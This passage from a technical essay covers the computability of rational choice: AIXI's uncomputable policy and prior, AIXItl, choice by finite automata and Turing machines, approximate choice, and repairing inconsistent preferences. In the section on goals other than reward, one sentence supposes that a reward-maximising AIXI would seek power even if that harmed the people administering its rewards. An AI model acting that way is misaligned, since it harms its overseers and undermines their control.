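and it takes an action that is at least as good as all the others. This relation is complete and transitive. Each action, together with the best policy for continuing, is a lottery over sequences of rewards, and AIXI ranks these lotteries by expected utility.

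Hutter also defines a relation between policies, in which one policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under ξ is at least as high after every history. Many pairs of policies are incomparable, because each does better than the other after some histories. AIXI's policy, however, is at least as intelligent as every other.

### The prior

The universal mixture ξ is AIXI's prior, its beliefs before it observes anything. A program can approximate ξ from below by running more environment programs for longer and adding their contributions. It can't determine how close the approximation is, because an environment program that has produced nothing so far may still contribute. Some environment programs stop producing percepts, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can filter them out. The probabilities that ξ assigns to the possible next percepts can therefore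 add up to less than 1.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI's actions are uncomputable, which does not follow from its prior being uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. We could then write an environment that uses this program to predict each action. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as predicted, and once the agent deviates, it gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle.

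This environment is computable, so ξ gives it a positive weight, say one millionth. AIXI always acts as predicted and receives 0. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value it expects approaches 0 and eventually falls below a millionth (on a scale where a reward of 1 in every cycle has value 1). But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least a millionth, and so is the expected value of deviating. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program predicts its actions. The argument works for any programming language used to measure the lengths of environments.

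### Conditioning on what the agent has observed

AIXI predicts the next percept by dividing the probability of the history extended by that percept by the probability of the history alone. A program can approximate both probabilities from below, but the ratio of its estimates can rise or fall as they improve. If the initial estimates are 0.02 for the extended history and 0.04 for the history alone, the ratio is 0.5. If the estimate for the history alone rises to 0.08, the ratio falls to 0.25, and if the estimate for the extended history then rises to 0.06, the ratio rises to 0.75. In general, such a conditional probability is limit computable, but no program can approximate it only from below or only from above.

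This division does not affect which action is best, because the divisor is the same for every action. But an agent that accepts a small loss must know the divisor to tell how large a loss is.

Conditioning can be uncomputable even when the prior is computable. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs a pair of random quantities that a program can generate together to any precision, but no program can compute the probabilities of one given the other.

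The generating program first picks a whole number N, which is 0 with probability 4/5, with each later number a fifth as likely as the one before. It then runs the Nth program in a list of all programs and, at each step, prints one binary digit of a number X between 0 and 1. The digits are fair coin tosses, except that if the Nth program halts, the digit printed at the step when it halts is 0 with probability 2/3.

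Suppose we see X and want to infer N. If the Nth program never halts, the digits of X are as likely as they would be if every toss were fair. If it halts, they are 4/3 times as likely when the digit at the step where it halts is 0, and 2/3 times as likely when that digit is 1. Bayes' rule divides by the average of these factors over all N. Multiplying this average by 15/4 gives a number whose nth digit in base 5, counting from 0, is 3 if the nth program never halts and 2 or 4 if it does. An algorithm that computed the conditional probabilities would therefore let us determine which programs halt.

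Suppose an agent with a computable prior sees X and chooses between a ticket that wins a prize if N is 0 and a ticket that wins the same prize with probability r. The agent assigns utility 1 to the prize and 0 to nothing. No program that reads X can confirm all the agent's strict preferences, because those preferences would determine the probability that N is 0 given X. Ackerman and colleagues' theorem rules out even a program that works only on a set of values of X with total probability above 5/6.

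These difficulties depend on observing X with unlimited precision. Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning is computable if the observation comes from a discrete set in which every value has positive probability, or if suitable computable probability densities exist. Conditioning is also computable if the measurement includes independent random error with a bounded, computable density. Such error blurs the late digits of X, which carry the information about slow programs.

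AIXI does not face this problem because its percepts come from a finite set. Ackerman and colleagues distinguish their theorem from results about universal priors, which are not computable to begin with.

### The infinite horizon

An agent that plans for a fixed number of cycles can, in principle, work backwards from the last one, averaging over percepts and choosing the best action at each step. With an infinite horizon, the definition of value must cover the case where an environment stops producing percepts.

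Hutter's definition of value for the infinite case, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, is the limit, as m grows, of the expected reward over the first m cycles, counting only histories that last at least m cycles. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and then the environment continues forever without further reward. The iterative value of α is 0, because histories that begin with α end and so are not counted when m is large, and the agent therefore chooses β. Leike and Hutter prefer a recursive definition, which counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent chooses α.

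The recursive definition is also easier to compute. Rewards are never negative, so including another cycle never lowers the expected total, and a program can approximate that total from below. Under the iterative definition, an environment may give high rewards for a thousand cycles and then end, which removes its whole contribution. Simulating any finite number of cycles cannot rule out a later ending.

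### Ties between actions

No algorithm can decide in general whether two actions are equally good, so a program that approximates their values may never choose between them if they are tied, even though either would be optimal.

Hutter wrote in 2003 that an algorithm can produce a sequence of outputs that converges to AIXI's exact action. This procedure works for a fixed horizon when no two actions tie. It may fail when there are ties, or with an infinite horizon and iterative values.

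Leike and Hutter proved that if the values belong to one level of the arithmetical hierarchy, there is an optimal policy at most one level higher. A near-optimal policy, whose value is always within some margin ε of the best, need not be harder to compute than the values. The margin can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

### The level of each variant

A computable policy belongs to level Δ₁, and a limit computable one to Δ₂. A program could compute a Δ₂ policy if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given ordinary program halts. Δ₃ requires a second oracle, which determines whether programs with the first oracle halt, and Δ₄ requires a third, which does the same for programs with the second.

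The table gives the lowest level that Leike and Hutter established for each agent, followed by a problem that is no harder than determining the agent's choices. Σ₁ stands for deciding whether a program halts, Π₂ for deciding whether it halts on every input, and Σ₃ for deciding whether it halts on all but finitely many inputs.

| Agent | Definition of value | Horizon | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
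|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends (AIMU) | Either | Either | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| Knows its environment, which may end (AINU) | Recursive | Either | Δ₃, at least Π₂ | Δ₂, at least Σ₁ |
| AINU | Iterative | Fixed | Δ₃, at least Π₂ | Δ₂, at least Σ₁ |
| AINU | Iterative | Infinite | Δ₄, at least Σ₃ | Δ₃, at least Π₂ |
| AIXI | Recursive | Either | Δ₃, at least Σ₁ | Δ₂, at least Σ₁ |
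| AIXI | Iterative | Fixed | Δ₃, at least Σ₁ | Δ₂, at least Σ₁ |
| AIXI | Iterative | Infinite | Δ₄, at least Π₂ | Δ₃, at least Π₂ |

The lower bounds for AINU hold for specially constructed environments. Those for near-optimal AIXI hold for specially chosen universal machines, where choosing a machine amounts to choosing a programming language. Only the theorem that exact AIXI is uncomputable covers every universal machine. For the recursive version, the bounds do not settle whether the exact policy is limit computable.

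The first row shows how much of the difficulty comes from the prior. If the agent knows the environment, the environment never ends, and the discounting is computable, a program can compute near-optimal actions by planning far enough ahead that later rewards hardly matter. If each cycle counts half as much as the one before, the first ten cycles carry all but about a thousandth of the total weight. AIXI can plan equally far ahead, but no program can compute the probabilities it needs.

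In one of Leike and Hutter's proofs, an AINU agent with an infinite horizon chooses between α, which never gives a reward, and β. Its environment is a mixture of infinitely many simpler environments. In the ith one, β gives a reward of 1 in each cycle t, but that environment continues past cycle t only if a search finds a number k with a certain property. Under the iterative definition, β is worth more than α exactly when, for some i, every t has a suitable k. Otherwise the actions tie and the agent takes α.

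For some properties, asking whether there is an i such that for every t there is a k with the property is as hard as any question at level Σ₃. "There is an i" comes from the mixture, "for every t" from the infinite horizon, and "there is a k" from probabilities that a program can approximate only from below. An agent that accepts a small loss can consider only finitely many of the simpler environments, because the rest have very little total weight. It then no longer has to answer the "there is an i" part of the question.

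### Goals other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. One motive is to let users specify an agent's goals, since AIXI, in pursuing reward, would arguably seek power even if that harmed the people who administer the rewards.

Using a general utility function also means deciding how to treat the probability that goes missing when environment programs stop producing percepts. If it is treated as a chance of death, the agent needs a utility for each finite history. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation and propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing it over possible continuations and uses the lowest resulting expected utility, as in max–min expected utility. This minimum is a Choquet integral.

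Interpreting missing probability as death or as ignorance can reverse a preference. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is an even chance that the environment ends before giving the reward. The reward in cycle t is multiplied by 1/2^t. If ending means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If the missing probability represents ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle. Always taking action 2 is then worth 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so it is the better policy. The two interpretations agree when rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible.

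The ignorance interpretation also makes values easier to approximate. If the utility function is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards may be negative, because an environment that seemed to have ended may later produce negative rewards that lower the estimate.

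Even with this improvement, near-optimal choice for AIXI remains limit computable at best, because at any stage the action with the lower estimate may still turn out to be better. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

### When expected utility does not exist

AIXI's preference relation is uncomputable, but it is well defined because rewards are bounded and discounted. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc proved that when an agent's utility function is unbounded, its expected utilities can be undefined, so it cannot compare them.

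De Blanc's agent assigns a utility to each infinite sequence of percepts. The proof requires only a program that confirms lower bounds on utility for some finite sequences, with no limit on how large these bounds can be. The utility function need not be computable in the sense introduced for the button example, which requires both upper and lower bounds that approach the true utility. The agent must also give every computable environment a positive probability, and a program must compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description.

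The proof uses the fact that short programs can print enormous numbers. Let B(j) be the largest number printed by any of the first j programs in a list. For every computable function f, B(j) exceeds f(j) for infinitely many j. We can turn each program into an environment that fits everything the agent has observed so far and then supplies percepts whose utility is at least the number the program prints. For some computable function f, the environments built from the first j programs each have probability at least 1/f(j). Whenever B(j) exceeds f(j), the probability of one of these environments multiplied by its utility is at least 1. The sum that defines expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and cannot converge.

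For example, a program that prints 10^(10^10) fits on one line. If an environment with that utility takes 200 bits to describe, its probability might be about 6 × 10^−61, which is not nearly small enough to offset a number with ten billion digits.

These environments ignore the agent's actions, so the result applies to every policy. If utility is unbounded only above, each policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same computable way, every policy's expected utility is undefined. An oracle for the halting problem would not help, because there is no correct answer to compute.

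If there are only finitely many possible percepts, as for AIXI, a computable utility function is continuous on a compact set, so it is bounded and the problem in de Blanc's theorem does not arise. But the theorem does apply to an agent that waits for a light to turn on and assigns utility n if this first happens in cycle n, and 0 if it never happens. This utility is unbounded, and a program can confirm its value once the light is on. The utility function is not computable in the stricter sense, because the utility has no finite upper bound while the light stays off.

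De Blanc considers bounded utility the simplest remedy. Another is to exclude some computable environments. An uncomputable utility function can also work. For example, if the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. Utility could also depend on something other than percepts. De Blanc calls the assumption that it depends on percepts perhaps the most questionable one, because it is like caring about how one perceives one's family instead of about the family itself.

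### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI. It is compared only with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. In every cycle, each program outputs an action and a value for its policy. A program is valid if this value never exceeds its true expected reward under ξ.

Before its first action, AIXItl checks every text of a chosen length to see whether it is a proof that some program is valid. It keeps each program of at most l bits that has such a proof. In each cycle it runs all of these programs for up to t steps and takes the action with the highest claim. A program that doesn't finish in time gets a claim of 0.

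The method relies on approximating values from below. A program that runs such an approximation for a fixed time and outputs the result cannot overestimate the value, so some valid programs are easy to prove valid. With more time, their outputs can come arbitrarily close to the best possible value.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's claimed value is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits whose validity has a proof within the chosen length. But a policy with a higher claimed value may have a lower true value. If one program has a claimed value of 0.3 and a true value of 0.9, and another has a claimed value of 0.4 and a true value of 0.45, AIXItl follows the second. It also ignores good programs whose validity has no proof or only a very long one. It may switch programs in every cycle, and Hutter notes that taking over another player's strategy in the middle of a chess game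 is usually hard.

Each cycle takes time of the order of t × 2^l. If l is 100 and each program takes a microsecond, a cycle takes about 4 × 10^16 years. The search for proofs takes even longer, because its time grows exponentially with proof length, and the proofs are typically much longer than the programs.

### A standard to approximate or a poor guide

Hutter sees AIXI as defining the problem that builders of intelligent agents face. In his view, it reduces artificial intelligence to questions about computation, and a formal theory can be a great step forward even if nobody can compute its answers. He compares it to the theory of universal prediction. That theory is also uncomputable, but researchers derived from it the minimum description length principle, a practical method for choosing between statistical models.

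Leike and Hutter set a stricter requirement, that an ideal agent be limit computable. They argue that an ideal no ordinary program can approach would be "useless to guide practical research". The near-optimal version of AIXI with recursive values meets this requirement. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a limit-computable agent that explores more and is optimal in a weak long-run sense.

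The test is weak for practical purposes, because there is no estimate of how long a program for a limit-computable policy must run before its current answer is good. Hutter describes the convergence for AIXI as extremely slow and of no direct use.

A more serious objection to AIXI as a standard is that its weights depend on the programming language used to measure the lengths of environments. For prediction, this effect fades as data accumulate, but an agent that acts may never collect the data that would correct its prior. If the language gives a very short program to an environment in which any departure from a fixed routine leads to hell, AIXI may follow the routine forever and never discover that the danger is imaginary.

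In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter give two examples of universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also examine the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score under its own prior, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another universal prior. Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior.

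An oracle for the halting problem would let an agent overcome much of AIXI's uncomputability, but it would not determine which universal machine to use. AIXI's formula defines a different preference relation for each machine, so anyone who wants to approximate AIXI must first justify choosing one.

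## Acting on a relation that cannot be computed

An agent that runs as a program makes computable choices, because a single algorithm picks an option from every menu in finitely many steps. If no algorithm always picks a best option under a given preference relation, the agent will fail to pick a best option from some menus.

An undecidable relation does not always force such departures, because choosing can be easier than comparing. For the agent that wants a program that halts, no algorithm can determine, for every program x, whether x is as good as a program s that halts immediately. But the agent can always choose well between x and s by taking s.

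If a program C always stops and picks one program from any pair, then from some pair it picks a program that runs forever over one that halts. To construct such a pair, we write two programs, x and y, that both begin by running C on the pair (x, y). They can do this because a theorem of Stephen Kleene's allows programs to reconstruct their own texts and each other's. If C picks x, then x runs forever and y halts. If C picks y, then y runs forever and x halts.

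### The oracle argument

The same limit applies to an agent with very simple preferences. Suppose an agent prefers $1 to nothing and can earn $1 by correctly answering the question "Does program x halt?" If it always chooses the best option, it answers correctly for every x, and its answers solve the halting problem. No program can do this, so an agent that is perfectly rational in this sense would have to be an oracle. The difficulty lies in working out which answer earns the dollar, since comparing $1 with nothing is trivial.

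Standard probability theory does not allow an agent to believe that there is a 30 per cent chance that x halts. The theory assigns probabilities to sets of possible circumstances, and whether x halts is a mathematical fact that holds in all circumstances or in none, so its probability is 1 or 0. An agent whose beliefs obey the theory therefore always wins the dollar. One could hold that a rational agent only has to maximise expected utility given its beliefs, so an agent that gives x a 30 per cent chance of halting should answer no, even if x does halt. Allowing that belief means relaxing the theory of belief as well as the theory of choice.

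A program can still win most of the time. It might run x for a billion steps and answer no if x has not halted. It is then wrong only about programs that halt later. A higher limit corrects some of these errors, but no limit corrects them all.

### Machines that choose from menus

Economists have studied similar limits through choice functions, which assign to each menu the options an agent would accept from it. In Marcel Richter's sense, a choice function is rational if there is a preference relation under which the accepted options on every menu are the best ones. An agent that accepts only b from {a, b, c} but only a from {a, b} is not rational in this sense. If b is among the best options in {a, b, c}, it is at least as good as a, so the agent should also accept b from {a, b}.

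Kramer (1967), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning the Theory of Decision-Making*, examined whether a finite automaton can choose rationally. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads the menu as a string of symbols and writes the name of its choice. Kramer's theorem, as restated in Lewis's *Recursive Rational Choice* (1981), is that no such machine chooses correctly from every finite menu if the preference relation is complete and sorts the options into infinitely many levels of indifference.

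A simplified proof covers machines that read the menu once, from left to right. Because there are infinitely many options but only finitely many states, some four options w, x, y and z, listed from most to least preferred, leave the machine in the same state after it reads any one of them first. On the menus "w, x", "w, y" and "w, z", the machine must write w. It writes the same symbols while reading w each time, so it must also write the same symbols while reading x, y or z in second place. By the same argument, applied to the menus "x, w", "y, w" and "z, w", it writes the same symbols while reading x, y or z in first place. The machine therefore gives the same output for "x, y" as for "y, z", but the correct outputs are x and y.

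The theorem applies even to an agent that wants the larger of two whole numbers, which a program in any ordinary language can find. This is because a machine with finitely many states cannot store a number of unlimited length while it reads the next one. The result also depends on how the menu is written on the tape. If the tape presented one digit of each number at a time, a small machine could copy the digits until they differed, and from then on copy those of the larger number.

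Lewis studied choice by Turing machines, which have unlimited memory and can carry out any algorithm. The options are bundles of goods whose quantities a program can approximate, each menu is a set whose membership a program can decide, and a computable function ranks the bundles. Lewis calls a choice function representable if machines can list the menus and list the sets of chosen bundles, and realisable if a machine can also decide which chosen set belongs to which menu. Lewis proved that, apart from trivial cases, no such choice function is realisable on a list with infinitely many different menus. *The minimum degree of recursively representable choice functions* finds that realising one is at least as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input.

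Lewis warns against concluding that computable rational choice does not exist, and grants that other definitions of "realisable" would be reasonable. In Lewis's closing example, the menus are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the agent picks the largest number. Lewis argues that no machine can realise this choice function. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because a program that receives the list {1, 2, …, j} can return its last member.

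Choice can be uncomputable even when preferences and menus are both computable. Suppose a menu contains 0 and at most one other number, n, which is included if program x halts after exactly n steps. The agent prefers any positive number to 0. A program can decide whether a given number is on the menu and can compare any two numbers. But the agent should choose 0 exactly when x never halts, and no program can decide that for every x, so no program chooses correctly from every such menu.

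Limited memory also affects choices from short lists. In *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, Salant models the agent as an automaton and measures the complexity of a choice rule by the number of states needed to carry it out. An agent that sees the options one at a time and wants the best has to remember the best so far, so a larger set of possible options requires more states. Salant proves that every rule simpler than utility maximisation shows framing effects, meaning that its choices depend on how the options are presented. For example, taking the first flat with two bedrooms requires little memory, but the order of the list can change which flat the agent takes. Salant also proves that the best trade-off between utility and complexity leads to "good enough" rules of this kind, with behaviour that depends on what the agent has already seen.

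### Keeping the losses small

An agent that cannot always choose the best option may still come close. Suppose the menu is finite, each lottery has finitely many outcomes, and programs can approximate all the utilities and probabilities to any precision. The agent picks a margin ε, estimates each expected utility to within ε/2, and takes the lottery with the highest estimate. The estimate for the best lottery is at most ε/2 too low and the estimate for the chosen lottery is at most ε/2 too high, so the chosen lottery is at most ε worse than the best. The procedure always stops, even if some lotteries have equal expected utility, because the agent never has to check whether they do.

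With this method, the agent's choice between the same two lotteries can depend on which approximations it receives. Take the earlier comparison between p, which has expected utility 0.5, and q, which gives a with probability t and c otherwise. If t = 0.47 and ε = 0.02, the agent always chooses p. If t is exactly 0.5, one list of approximations may lead it to estimate q's expected utility as 0.505, and another as 0.495. If its estimate for p is 0.5, it chooses q in the first case and p in the second.

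Any program's choice between two lotteries must sometimes depend on the fractions that describe them, unless the program always picks the first lottery or always picks the second. This follows from the earlier argument that only trivial relations over real-valued lotteries are decidable.

Randomising, as MacIver suggests, does avoid it. Let d be the expected utility of the first lottery minus that of the second. The agent takes the first with probability 1/2 + d/(2ε) when d lies between −ε and ε, and always takes the better lottery when the difference is larger. This probability depends only on the lotteries, and a program can approximate it. The average loss is greatest, at ε/8, when their expected utilities differ by ε/2 and the agent takes the worse lottery a quarter of the time.

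If the utility β of the middle outcome b is uncomputable, the agent can store a number within δ of it. The resulting error in comparing two lotteries is at most δ times the difference between their chances of b. That difference is at most 1, so a choice between two lotteries loses at most δ in expected utility. With several uncomputable utilities, each stored to within δ, the loss is at most 2δ. The agent's choices still satisfy all four axioms, because they exactly maximise expected utility for a slightly different utility function. However, somebody has to supply the stored digits, and if β encodes the halting problem, supplying its first 20 binary digits requires knowing which of 20 programs halt.

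Suppose an agent's outcomes are programs, and it gives utility 1 to those that halt and 0 to the rest. Storing more digits does not limit this agent's losses, and it loses a full unit of utility on the pair x and y from the start of this section. Giving it a table of a million programs that halt does not reduce the worst loss, because the agent with the table is another program and loses a full unit on another pair. Tossing coins can roughly halve the worst loss but cannot do better, because x and y can estimate which of them the agent is more likely to pick, and that one can run forever while the other halts.

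An impatient agent can choose almost optimally even if it cannot compute its preference relation. If it gives utility 1/(t + 1) to a program that halts after t steps, for example, it can run each program for 200 steps and lose at most 0.01 in utility on any choice. Discounting does not help AIXI in this way, because AIXI's probabilities are uncomputable.

The patient agent can still do well on average. Suppose the two programs are random draws from a fixed distribution. The agent runs both for T steps and picks one that has halted, if there is one. It can go wrong only if neither has halted by then and one halts later. The probability of this approaches zero as T grows, so a large enough T makes errors rarer than one in a hundred.

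If each program has a positive probability that we can compute, no algorithm can find a suitable T for every error rate, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. To decide whether a particular program halts, we could ask for a T at which the total probability of programs that halt later is below that program's probability. If the program is still running after T steps, it never halts. As with the digits of β, a designer could store a suitable T but has no general way to compute it.

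### Near-ties

An agent that works with estimates may want to ignore small differences. Suppose it regards two lotteries as equally good if their expected utilities differ by at most 0.01, and that p, q and r have expected utilities of 0.500, 0.509 and 0.518. The agent is indifferent between p and q, and between q and r, but prefers r to p. Its strict preferences are still transitive, but its indifference is not, so its preferences have no numerical representation.

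A trader can exploit this if the agent accepts trades between lotteries it regards as equally good. The agent starts with r, trades it for q, and then trades q for p. It now prefers r to p by 0.018, so it will pay a fee worth 0.005 to get r back. It ends the round with r but has lost the fee, and the trader can repeat the process.

If the agent makes an exchange only when the alternative is better by more than 0.01, fee included, every exchange raises its expected utility, so no series of exchanges can return it to an earlier lottery with less money. It could also accept near-ties but refuse anything more than 0.01 worse than a lottery it held earlier. It would then exchange r for q but refuse p, and its total loss could not exceed 0.01.

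Rounding each expected utility to the nearest hundredth makes indifference transitive, but it separates nearly equal values such as 0.5049 and 0.5051. It also brings back the difficulty with ties, because a program that can only approximate a number may never determine which way to round it.

An agent that takes the lottery with the highest estimate does not create cycles if it stores one estimate for each lottery and reuses it. If it makes a new estimate for each choice, it may prefer p to q today and q to p tomorrow. A trader who can predict these errors could charge the agent for both exchanges.

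### Repairing inconsistent preferences

Some agents have inconsistent preferences to begin with. In one of niplav's examples, an assistant that wants to serve a gambler may find that the gambler's preferences are circular and lead to predictable losses at the casino. The assistant then needs a consistent set of preferences close to the gambler's original ones.

One of niplav's two methods for finitely many sure options searches for the strict rankings closest to the agent's preferences. It removes as few preferences as it takes to break every cycle, then fills in the remaining gaps, and it does this in every possible way. Many rankings often tie for closest. If the agent has no preferences among ten options, all 3,628,800 strict rankings are equally close.

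Finding even one of the closest rankings is NP-hard. niplav proves this from Slater's problem, which starts with a tournament in which every player has played every other. The task is to rank the players so that the ranking contradicts as few results as possible. An algorithm that repaired preferences this way would also solve Slater's problem.

The other method uses HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues developed for combining incomplete ratings from many voters. It gives each option a number, choosing the numbers so that their differences fit the stated preferences with the smallest sum of squared errors. This takes polynomial time, and the differences are unique. But options can tie, for example when an agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, all with equal strength.

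niplav also tested how well the methods preserve the parts of a relation that are already consistent, meaning groups of options that the agent ranks completely and without cycles. In random samples with seven options, the largest such groups survived in 93 per cent of cases on average when the method changed as few preferences as possible, and in 83 per cent with HodgeRank. The first method also keeps a group of options on top if the agent prefers every member of the group to every option outside it. niplav conjectures that HodgeRank does the same, having checked all relations with up to five options.

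A method that preserves every consistent part of an agent's preferences in at least one of the rankings it returns will sometimes return an unmanageable number of them. niplav's proof uses cycles of three options, ordered so that the agent prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one. With ten cycles, or 30 options, the largest consistent parts contain two options from each cycle, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, of them. A ranking can agree with only two of the three preferences in a cycle, so it preserves at most 2^10, or 1,024, of these parts. The method would therefore need at least 58 rankings for 30 options, and more than 10^17 for 300 options.

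HodgeRank can also repair some preferences over lotteries if the preference between each pair of sure outcomes has a numerical strength. The Allais agent described earlier had strengths of 1 for a over b, 11 for b over c and 13 for a over c. The closest utilities have differences of 4/3, 34/3 and 38/3, so β is 34/38, or about 0.895. This is below 10/11, so the repaired agent no longer prefers the certain million in the first Allais choice but keeps its preference in the second.

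The result depends on the strengths, which the choices do not fully determine. Strengths of 1, 12 and 13.3 fit the same two Allais choices but give a β of about 0.917. With these strengths, the repaired agent keeps its preference for the certain million and reverses its other preference. Someone who knows only what the agent chose cannot use HodgeRank to determine which choice was the mistake.

niplav found no method for repairing arbitrary relations over lotteries. HodgeRank could treat each lottery on the grid of 5,151 as a separate option, but the resulting ranking might violate independence, because the method would ignore how the lotteries are related. If probabilities can be any real numbers, looking for the ranking that changes the fewest preferences no longer makes sense, because every candidate may change infinitely many.

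A partial substitute is to ask the agent about a few thousand random pairs of lotteries and choose the utilities that agree with the most answers. This is easy with three outcomes, because one only has to fit the order of the outcomes and β. With many outcomes it is NP-hard in general, because fitting answers about pairs of sure outcomes is already Slater's problem. The resulting utilities also depend on how one draws the pairs. The method requires someone who can answer the questions, so it is of little use for a relation that nobody can evaluate.

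### Must a rational preference be usable?

These limits count against an agent's rationality only if rationality requires something the agent could carry out. Joyce denies that it does, because on the account Lopez-Wild quotes, expected utility is a standard for judging choices, not a method of making them. On this view, the oracle argument is not an objection to the theory. A bet on whether a program halts has a right answer, just as a sum does, and an agent that gives the wrong one falls short of the standard through no fault of its own.

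The philosopher David Lewis took a similar view of the probabilities and utilities in his own theory. He thought it very unlikely that a real person could store functions containing so much information, but plausible that someone who had them would act much as we do. The computable cases above give this some support, since an agent that stores 20 digits of β acts almost exactly like one that has them all. They don't support it for agents whose outcomes encode the halting problem, because every program that chooses for such an agent sometimes makes the worst possible choice.

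Lopez-Wild also distinguishes theories that treat utilities as real features of the mind from those that treat them only as a way to describe choices. On the first kind of theory, an agent that can introspect on its utilities should calculate expected utilities, so uncomputability is a direct obstacle. On the second, an agent that runs as a program avoids the problem because its β is always computable.

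Richter and Wong take the opposite position to Joyce's in *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*: "I can't use a preference that I can't compute." They apply this principle to prices and quantities too, and also consider a weaker version, in which an agent can use only what it can define. The β that encodes the halting problem meets the weaker requirement, because one sentence defines it, but not the stronger one.

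Richter and Wong examine how much of classical economics holds under each restriction. Utility representations and consumer demand functions still exist under both, and the fundamental theorems of welfare economics still hold. A competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply meets demand, is still guaranteed to exist if agents are limited to what they can define, but not if they are limited to what they can compute. The usual proof of existence relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Richter and Wong point out elsewhere fails for computable numbers.

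The economist Ariel Rubinstein has also proposed limiting preferences to those that an agent can define in its own language. This can rule out many ordinary preferences if the language is limited. For example, an agent that can say only which of two flats is larger and which is cheaper can state the rule "take the larger, and if they are the same size, take the cheaper", but not how many square metres are worth an extra $100 a month. A richer language would allow that trade-off, and a language as rich as ordinary mathematics would allow preferences that no program can follow.

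Richter and Wong's principle seems right if using a preference means following it exactly on every menu. It is too strong if approximate use counts, because an agent can act on an uncomputable β with an arbitrarily small loss. It is more useful to distinguish relations that some program can follow with a small loss on every menu from relations for which every program has large losses on some menus.

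The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that every agent can meet. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program its machine could run would achieve higher expected utility in its environment. The standard applies to the whole program rather than to each choice, so it allows for mistakes that no available program could avoid without making worse ones elsewhere. A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them is optimal.

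Bounded optimality requires only what the agent can do, but it still depends on the original preference relation. For the agent that wants programs that halt, a bounded optimal program might run each candidate for a stored number of steps T and then guess. The best T depends on which programs halt later, and no general method can compute that. Joyce's standard therefore still determines which program is better, and a designer who cannot evaluate it has to choose T by trial or from a partial estimate.
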